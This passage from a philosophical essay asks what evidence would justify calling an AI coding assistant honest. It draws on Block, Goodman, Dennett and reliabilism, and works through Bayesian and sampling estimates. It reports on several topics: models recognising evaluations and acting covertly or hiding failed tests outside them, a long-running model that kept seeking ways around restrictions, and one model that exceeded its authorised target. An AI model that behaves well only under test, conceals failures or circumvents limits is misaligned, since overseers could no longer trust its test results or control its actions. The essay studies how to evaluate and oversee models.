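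Success on all these tests would not show whether the trait is compact, meaning that it depends on one small part of the network. A vector added at one layer affects everything that later layers compute, so it can change a trait that depends on many parts of the network. Lu and colleagues think it is probably wrong to assume that the assistant character corresponds to a straight line in the space of activations, and they expect that some of it lies in the weights without appearing in the activations at all.

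### If the causes are scattered

Loi argues that a character could be real even if no compact mechanism underlies it. Its causes might be spread across the network, combine differently in different contexts, and lie partly in the prompt and the user's behavior. A failed search for a single direction would therefore count only against one view of how the character works, not against the claim that the model has a character.

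When a trait such as honesty has many scattered causes, it matters whether the same causes operate in different situations. Suppose the coding assistant's candour depends on 200 small parts of the network, none of which makes much difference alone. All 200 might help it to be candid about failed tests, unopened files and earlier mistakes, or a different group might be involved in each case. Under either arrangement, there might be no single direction that stands out, and the assistant's closing messages could be identical.

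A tester could find out whether the assistant's frankness about failed tests and about unopened files depends on the same parts or on separate groups by disabling a random half of the parts, recording how often the assistant admits each kind of problem, and repeating this with many different halves. If the parts are shared and matter about equally for each kind, disabling a half that makes the assistant hide failed tests will usually also make it hide that it left files unopened. If the groups are separate, the two rates will vary almost independently. The assistant's candour would have no compact cause in either case, but its frankness about failed tests would be a good guide to its frankness about files only if the parts are shared.

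## Whether character can be attributed while its causes are unknown

Most people who call a coding assistant honest will never measure its activations or disable parts of its network. They have its messages, perhaps some test results that the company has published, and whatever they know about similar products. People judge one another on much the same basis. An employer doesn't scan a bookkeeper's brain before trusting her with the accounts, and he wouldn't know what to look for if he did. The comparison suggests an argument from parity:

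1. We are often justified in attributing character to people without knowing the neural causes of their conduct.
2. What justifies us is their conduct in varied circumstances over time.
3. We can get evidence of that kind about language models.
4. So we can be justified in attributing character to a model without knowing the causes of its conduct.

The argument concludes only that such attributions *can* be justified. It lends no support to the programmer's remark until somebody has gathered the evidence.

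Few people would reject the first premise, because they would then have to give up nearly everything they believe about one another's characters. The psychological evidence on consistency supports narrowing these judgments (to "she is honest with money", for example) rather than abandoning them. The other two premises need more care.

### What people have in common

When a bookkeeper has kept accurate accounts for a year, her employer expects accurate accounts the next year. He relies on her record, but also on knowing why people usually steal, that habits seldom change overnight, and that a pretence is hard to keep up for a year. He learned this from dealing with other people, and it applies to her because human brains develop in similar ways and people want many of the same things.

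Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, make a similar point by comparing language models with animals. We can be fairly sure that an animal wants to eat, flee, fight or mate, so we can infer what it believes from what it does. Nobody is sure what drives a language model has, if any, so we have to infer both its goals and its beliefs from its behavior.

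Shared biology isn't strictly necessary, though. Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, imagines that we meet Martians who behave just as we do. We trade with them, read their journals and enjoy their films before psychologists discover that their minds process information quite differently from ours. Block thinks it would be crude chauvinism to conclude from this that the Martians are not intelligent. The same seems true of honesty. If a Martian had repaid her debts for thirty years, the discovery would not make her untrustworthy.

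But by then we would have dealt with Martians for a long time, often when they had something to lose. When the first ship landed, a week of good conduct by a Martian would have been weaker evidence of character than a week of good conduct by a human stranger. So the second premise is incomplete, because conduct justifies a judgment of character only if we also have some reason to think the conduct we have seen is representative of the rest. Biology and long experience give us that reason for people, but we have to look for it elsewhere for models.

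### What models have in common

Copies of a model share the same weights, so a test of one copy under a given prompt is a test of them all. A tester can also replay the same moment of a conversation many times, which no employer can do with a bookkeeper. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, think that behavioural evidence is much more limited for language models than for people, although we have perfect access to the models' insides. There can hardly be too little behavioural evidence about a widely used assistant, but we lack a long history with one individual because, as they point out, many agents start each session with no memory of the last.

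Generalising from one model to another is riskier than generalising from one person to another. Companies use different data and rewards, and may train a new version with a method nobody has tried.

Models also learn from an enormous number of descriptions of human character. A person who has written like a candid colleague for a year has usually been one, because the pretence would be difficult, but a model trained on candid colleagues' messages can easily imitate their tone. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, warn that success on a test is only "defeasible evidence" of the underlying ability, meaning that further facts can undermine it. The test questions may have been in the training data, or some superficial feature of them may have given the answers away. Suppose a researcher publishes a task with a failing invoice patch and explains that a good assistant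 would mention the failure. If the next model trains on that page, its frank message about invoices is about as informative as a pupil's correct answer to a question she saw the night before. Millière and Buckner recommend new test items and careful controls. They add that a failure can also mislead, when something unrelated to the ability caused it.

The third premise therefore holds for the amount of evidence we can get about models, but less clearly for its quality. How serious this is depends on which rival hypotheses fit the same evidence.

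### A machine that looks everything up

Block devised the most extreme rival. He supposes that a large team of programmers lists every conversation that someone could type in an hour and in which one party's replies are sensible. They might write the replies his Aunt Bertha would give. A simple machine stores the list. Each time someone types a remark, the machine picks a conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. For that hour it would converse as sensibly as Aunt Bertha, whatever anyone typed, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster" and that all the intelligence it displays belongs to the programmers. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how it comes about as well as on what the system does and would do.

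We can imagine a similar table for the coding assistant, with a frank closing message for every possible failure. An assistant that used this table would usually report failed tests, and would do so even in cases that never arise, so on a purely behavioural reading it is disposed to report them. But the entries for a failed test and an unreadable file are connected only in that the same people wrote both, so if honesty explains the messages, it is the programmers' honesty.

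No such machine could exist. If the user can choose among 1,000 remarks at each of 20 turns, there are 10⁶⁰ possible conversations, while the Earth contains only about 10⁵⁰ atoms. Millière and Buckner add that language models are not machines of this kind. The models memorise some of their training text word for word, but their capacity to memorise is limited, and they produce text that appears nowhere in their training data. The lookup table therefore doesn't seriously explain any real model's record, but it shows that even complete knowledge of what a system would do doesn't logically guarantee that a trait explains its behaviour, let alone that the system has a virtue.

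The programmer who only wants to know whether she will hear about failures can ignore Block's table, because by definition it would report them in every future case too. She has more reason to worry about partial tables, which cover only some cases. Block describes a man called Jones who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. His games are no evidence of his own skill, because the moves are theirs. A memorised answer to a published test is copied in the same way, and unlike the full table, it will be no help in the next case.

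### Which patterns to project

In the 1950s Nelson Goodman raised a problem about prediction that is closer to the programmer's difficulty. He called a thing "grue" if somebody examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. These observations fit both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but they give different predictions for emeralds first examined after that date. A pattern is projectible if it supports correct predictions about unobserved cases, and we can't tell from the observations alone which of the two patterns is projectible. Goodman answered that "green" is better entrenched, because people have already used it in many successful predictions.

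Every frank message that an assistant writes during a test fits both "it is frank" and "it is frank in tests and silent elsewhere". The second hypothesis is harder to dismiss than the hypothesis that emeralds are green until some date and blue afterwards, because we know of nothing about a date that would change a stone's colour. Developers reward a model when a person or program is grading it, so training rewards candour limited to graded situations as much as it rewards general candour. An assistant with the narrower tendency would seem generally candid in tests, much as an iron pot with a grenade attached would shatter when struck without being fragile.

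Entrenchment doesn't help much either. People have long used "honest" to predict how other people will behave, but have only recently used it for models. We have to find out whether it is projectible for models.

### How often models recognise a test

If a model is frank only in tests, it must be able to tell when it is being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported on training meant to stop models from acting covertly. Covert actions became much rarer, but the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. The researchers found that strengthening this belief reduced covert actions, while weakening it increased them. They could not rule out that part of the improvement came from the models recognising the tests.

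*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. The models judged 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model answered up to five questions about a record, and the record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. The researchers then calculated the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen test record a higher score than a randomly chosen real one, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 0.5. The results ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest models tested from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same company's older ones.

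These figures measure what a model can do when asked, not how often it considers the question unprompted or whether it then behaves differently. Some of the apparent skill may also reflect style. In one experiment by Li and colleagues, which model had written a real conversation accounted for 11.25% of the variation in the scores, and every judge rated Claude's conversations as more like real use than GPT's or Gemini's, so the researchers adjusted their results for this.

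Figures on unprompted recognition are harder to compare. Li and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in a test in up to a third of the runs in which Apollo studied its scheming, and that for Claude Sonnet 4.5 the rate rose from 20% to 80% during training. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned the possibility significantly more often than earlier models did. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's conclusion that the model can often recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports internal measurements suggesting that the model considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of the transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests. The 29% and the 80% measure different things, so they don't form a trend.

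Whether a model recognises a test matters only if recognition changes its behaviour, and there is evidence that it can. According to Li and colleagues, several groups have shifted models' behaviour on safety tests by altering the internal directions associated with test awareness. In Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.8, the model was much less likely than any earlier one to leave flawed code unreported, a result relevant to the programmer. The company also noticed "concerning hints" of evaluation awareness, which appeared to have only modest effects on behaviour. The improvement may well be genuine, but the programmer can't assume that it is equally large in her own work.

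### What a hundred passes are worth

Bayes' rule makes it possible to calculate how much a passed test should change her mind. Suppose she considers two hypotheses. An assistant with a *sound* disposition reports failed tests wherever they occur. An assistant with a *test-bound* disposition reports them whenever it recognises a test and often keeps silent otherwise. The rule is:

> odds after the result = odds before × (probability of the result if sound ÷ probability of the result if test-bound)

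She starts 90% confident that the disposition is sound, so the odds are 9 to 1. If a test-bound assistant would recognise every test, both hypotheses give a pass a probability of 1. The fraction in brackets is then 1, so a pass is no evidence for either hypothesis over the other, and the odds are still 9 to 1 after a million passes.

Now suppose that a test-bound assistant would recognise only 95% of the tests and would hide the failure in 40% of the remainder. It would fail 0.05 × 0.40 = 2% of all the tests. Its chance of passing 100 in a row is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 0.133. If a sound assistant always passes, the probability that this one is sound after 100 passes is:

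> 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.133) ≈ 0.985

Her doubt has fallen from 10% to 1.5%. The result depends heavily on how often the rival would fail:

| Tests that a test-bound assistant would fail | Confidence after 100 passes | Confidence after 1,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 91% | 96% |
| 2% | 98.5% | Over 99.99% |

Making tests more realistic is often more useful than adding more tests. If a test-bound assistant recognised only half of the more realistic tests, it would fail 0.50 × 0.40 = 20% of them, and its chance of passing ten in a row would be about 0.107. Ten passes on these tests would therefore be slightly stronger evidence than a hundred on the less realistic ones.

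The calculation also depends on her initial confidence. If she started at 50%, the same hundred passes would bring her to 88%. An employer can use what people have in common to roughly estimate how many bookkeepers are honest only while an auditor is in the building. But nobody knows how often training produces a test-bound model, so a starting figure of 90% needs its own argument. A real assistant with a sound disposition would also occasionally leave out a failure by chance, so testers would have to compare rates of omission rather than treat a single omission as a refutation.

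Apollo faced this problem when it tested GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. According to the news outlet Transformer, Apollo concluded that, given how often the model recognised tests, "low rates of misbehavior here do not provide substantial evidence" about whether it was aligned.

### No failures in 10,000 trials

Even an assistant that never recognises a test may fail too rarely for the testers to notice. If it hides a share *f* of failures, the chance of seeing no omission in *n* independent trials is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *f* at which this chance falls to 5%:

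> (1 − *f*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *f* ≈ 3/*n*

With 10,000 clean trials, the upper bound on the rate is about 3 in 10,000, because at any higher rate a run this clean would happen less than 5% of the time. If a firm's assistants encounter a million failed tests a year, they could still leave up to 300 unreported.

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases on a new test of difficult or impossible tasks, compared with 48% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference is very unlikely to be luck, since even in ten trials a model with Sol's rate would have only about a 0.14% chance of never overstepping. But how sure we can be that Astra's true rate is near zero depends on the number of trials. A hundred trials without overstepping would give an upper bound of about 3%, and a thousand would give about 0.3%.

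The formula assumes that the trials are independent and that testers drew them at random from the cases the claim covers. Ten thousand trials may be 100 tasks run 100 times each. If the assistant tends to do the same thing each time it gets the same task, the testers have learned about only 100 tasks, and the bound for a new task is closer to 3% than to 0.03%.

A condition can also be too rare to appear in a sample. Suppose the assistant hides every failure in one kind of project, which makes up 1 in 100,000 of all projects. A random sample of 10,000 projects has about a 90% chance of including none of that kind. The bound would be correct, since the overall rate of omissions is below 3 in 10,000, but a firm that did only that kind of project would never hear about a failure. OpenAI acknowledges in a note it added to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not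 establish reliability across settings.

### Conduct under new conditions

Sometimes the new condition is one that no earlier model could have faced. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company designed to work by itself for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model behaved in unwanted ways that the existing tests had not revealed. Earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they ran into a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it.

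The earlier models might have stopped at restrictions because they respected them or because they gave up easily. As long as every model gave up easily, testing whether a model stopped could not distinguish these explanations, and a tester who wrote "respects its limits" would have made correct predictions until models became more persistent. Similarly, a coding assistant that reports a failed test after five minutes' work might be candid, or it might only lack the persistence to find a way to make the failure disappear.

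OpenAI paused access to the model, built new tests from the failures, improved the training and added monitoring that follows a whole sequence of actions. It then restored limited access and reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. Part of the problem was that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and training them to remember kept them behaving as intended for longer. OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can cover every behaviour a model might show.

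### Patterns without a known cause

Some philosophers would say much of this worry about hidden causes is misplaced. Daniel Dennett held that if treating a system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires predicts its behaviour well, it really does have them. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) groups this view with theories on which beliefs and desires are dispositions to act. On all these views, an observer can find out what a system believes without knowing its inner structure. To avoid crediting thermometers with beliefs, Dennett adds that treating a system as an agent must explain it better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would.

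This gives a sensible standard for character. The assistant is honest if describing it as honest predicts its messages better than any simpler description does. If "it repeats test results" predicts them equally well, there is no reason to call the assistant honest. In one of the papers to which Dennett (1994) replied in *Get Real*, Brian McLaughlin and John O'Leary-Hawthorne classed his view as logical behaviourism, roughly the doctrine that statements about minds are really about behaviour. Block's lookup table is the obvious difficulty for any such doctrine, because its behaviour is as predictable as Aunt Bertha's.

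Smith and colleagues accept a version of Dennett's standard and use chess to show how a pattern can be real without a common inner cause. A program that searches through possible moves may often play a discovered attack, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for the piece behind it. Its opponent can learn to expect this. But the program doesn't need to contain anything that represents discovered attacks, since each one may result from a separate search. Smith and colleagues think this exact mechanism is unlikely in language models.

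Smith and colleagues are more doubtful that models have beliefs stable enough for such attributions. Honesty requires an assistant's message to match what it takes to be true, which a few words of context can change. Suppose the prompt mentions that the customer's tests are unreliable, and the assistant then writes that nothing important failed. The prompt may have changed its belief, led it to play along with a story, or given it a reason to mislead. The researchers argue that these explanations are hard to tell apart, especially in pure conversation, where there are no actions to compare with the model's words. A coding assistant is easier to judge because it also acts. If it writes that every test passed and then spends ten minutes trying to fix the one that failed, its actions contradict its message.

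Goldstein and Levinstein think this kind of instability may be the most serious threat to the view that language models have beliefs and desires. After reviewing how models play strategic games and carry out long coding tasks, they leave open whether models have robust dispositions to act. They suggest two replies. Each conversation may involve a different agent, which is stable while it lasts. Or one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may produce all the varied outputs, and models often write what they don't believe. The second reply would be a poor defence of the programmer's remark, because it explains the model's apparent instability by assuming that the model is often dishonest.

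### Trusting what nobody can explain

Doctors rightly prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone found out how it works. Reliabilism, a theory of knowledge that Alvin Goldman set out in 1979, explains why they were justified. On this theory, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer can't explain the process. In 2018 Juan Durán and Nico Formanek applied the idea to computer simulations whose workings nobody can follow in detail. They argued that scientists can trust the results if the methods have a good record, give similar results when varied, and agree with what experts know.

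The programmer's assistant may reliably report failures, but her belief about it is justified only if her way of judging assistants is reliable. A careless judge may pick a candid assistant by luck. She could check her method by looking at how its earlier verdicts turned out. If 50 models had passed a certain set of tests and 45 of them had then proved candid in real use, a pass would be right 90% of the time.

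Few records connect a model's results in tests with its conduct outside them, but such records are possible. OpenAI found that when it improved its long-running model's results on tests built from real incidents, the model also behaved more safely in use. This is one company's report about one model, but it is the right sort of evidence. AI models need such evidence more than aspirin does, because a model may recognise a test and behave differently during it.

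Reliabilists have a well-known difficulty deciding which process a belief comes from. What the programmer did could be described as "testing models", which may have a good record, as "testing models in short chats", which may have an even better one, or as "testing models in short chats in order to predict long tasks", which may have a bad one. She has to choose the description that fits how she plans to use the result, and there may be no record for a new kind of task.

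### Virtues as a target for training

The more a developer aims for good character instead of fixed rules, the harder it is to check success. Richard Ngo's *Aligning to Virtues* proposes training AIs towards virtues such as integrity and kindness rather than particular outcomes, strict principles or obedience. He observes that a rule against lying still permits someone to mislead, whereas a person with the virtue of honesty tries to make sure that others have understood correctly. He says the main downside is that virtues give AIs more leeway in their decisions, which makes it harder to tell whether the training has worked. He adds that this will become true of AIs in general anyway.

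A tester can check whether an assistant follows the rule "mention every failed test" from the log alone. Checking for honesty is harder because she must judge whether each message left the programmer with a true picture, and she will sometimes be wrong. Suppose graders misjudge 5% of honest messages and 5% of misleading ones. They will flag 5% of the messages from an assistant that never misleads anyone, and 0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 5.9% of the messages from one that misleads in 1% of cases. It would take thousands of messages to tell the two assistants apart, but a tester could detect a 1% rate of unmentioned failures from the log quite quickly.

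One commenter on Ngo's post objected that people agree on the names of virtues but disagree enormously about how to apply them, which would make the graders' errors larger. Ngo counts it as an advantage that a virtuous AI would use its knowledge of its own situation, but another commenter noted that some safety tests depend on the model believing a staged danger is real. An assistant with good judgement might reasonably treat a staged failure as less urgent than a real one, and the testers would then mark it down even though its judgement was correct.

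### The evidence each claim needs

The programmer's remark, "This model is honest about its mistakes", could make any of four claims. Each needs evidence of a different kind:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The model usually does this | A count from a random sample of real work, with each message checked against the log | A sample that leaves out some of the work |
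| It is disposed to do this | High rates across a stated range of conditions, with and without suspected masks, in tests that it can't tell from real work | A lower rate in use than in tests |
| A trait explains why it does this | Correct predictions about kinds of error that the testers set aside beforehand, and interventions that change its frankness about several kinds together | A simpler habit, such as repeating test results, that predicts the same messages |
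| It has a virtue | All of the above, good judgement where the usual habit would mislead, and an argument that its candour is good | The same messages when the reasons for them have changed |

Knowing the inner causes would add almost nothing to the first claim. It would help most with the second claim when testers can't make their tests realistic enough, because a measurement inside the network might then show whether the model behaves differently because it recognises a test. The third claim needs only partial knowledge of the causes, which researchers can get by retraining a model or interfering with its activity. A model's answers to a questionnaire about its own honesty support none of the four claims.

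On the strictest accounts of virtue, philosophers would have to say what counts as caring about a reason in a network before even a complete map of that network could settle the fourth claim.
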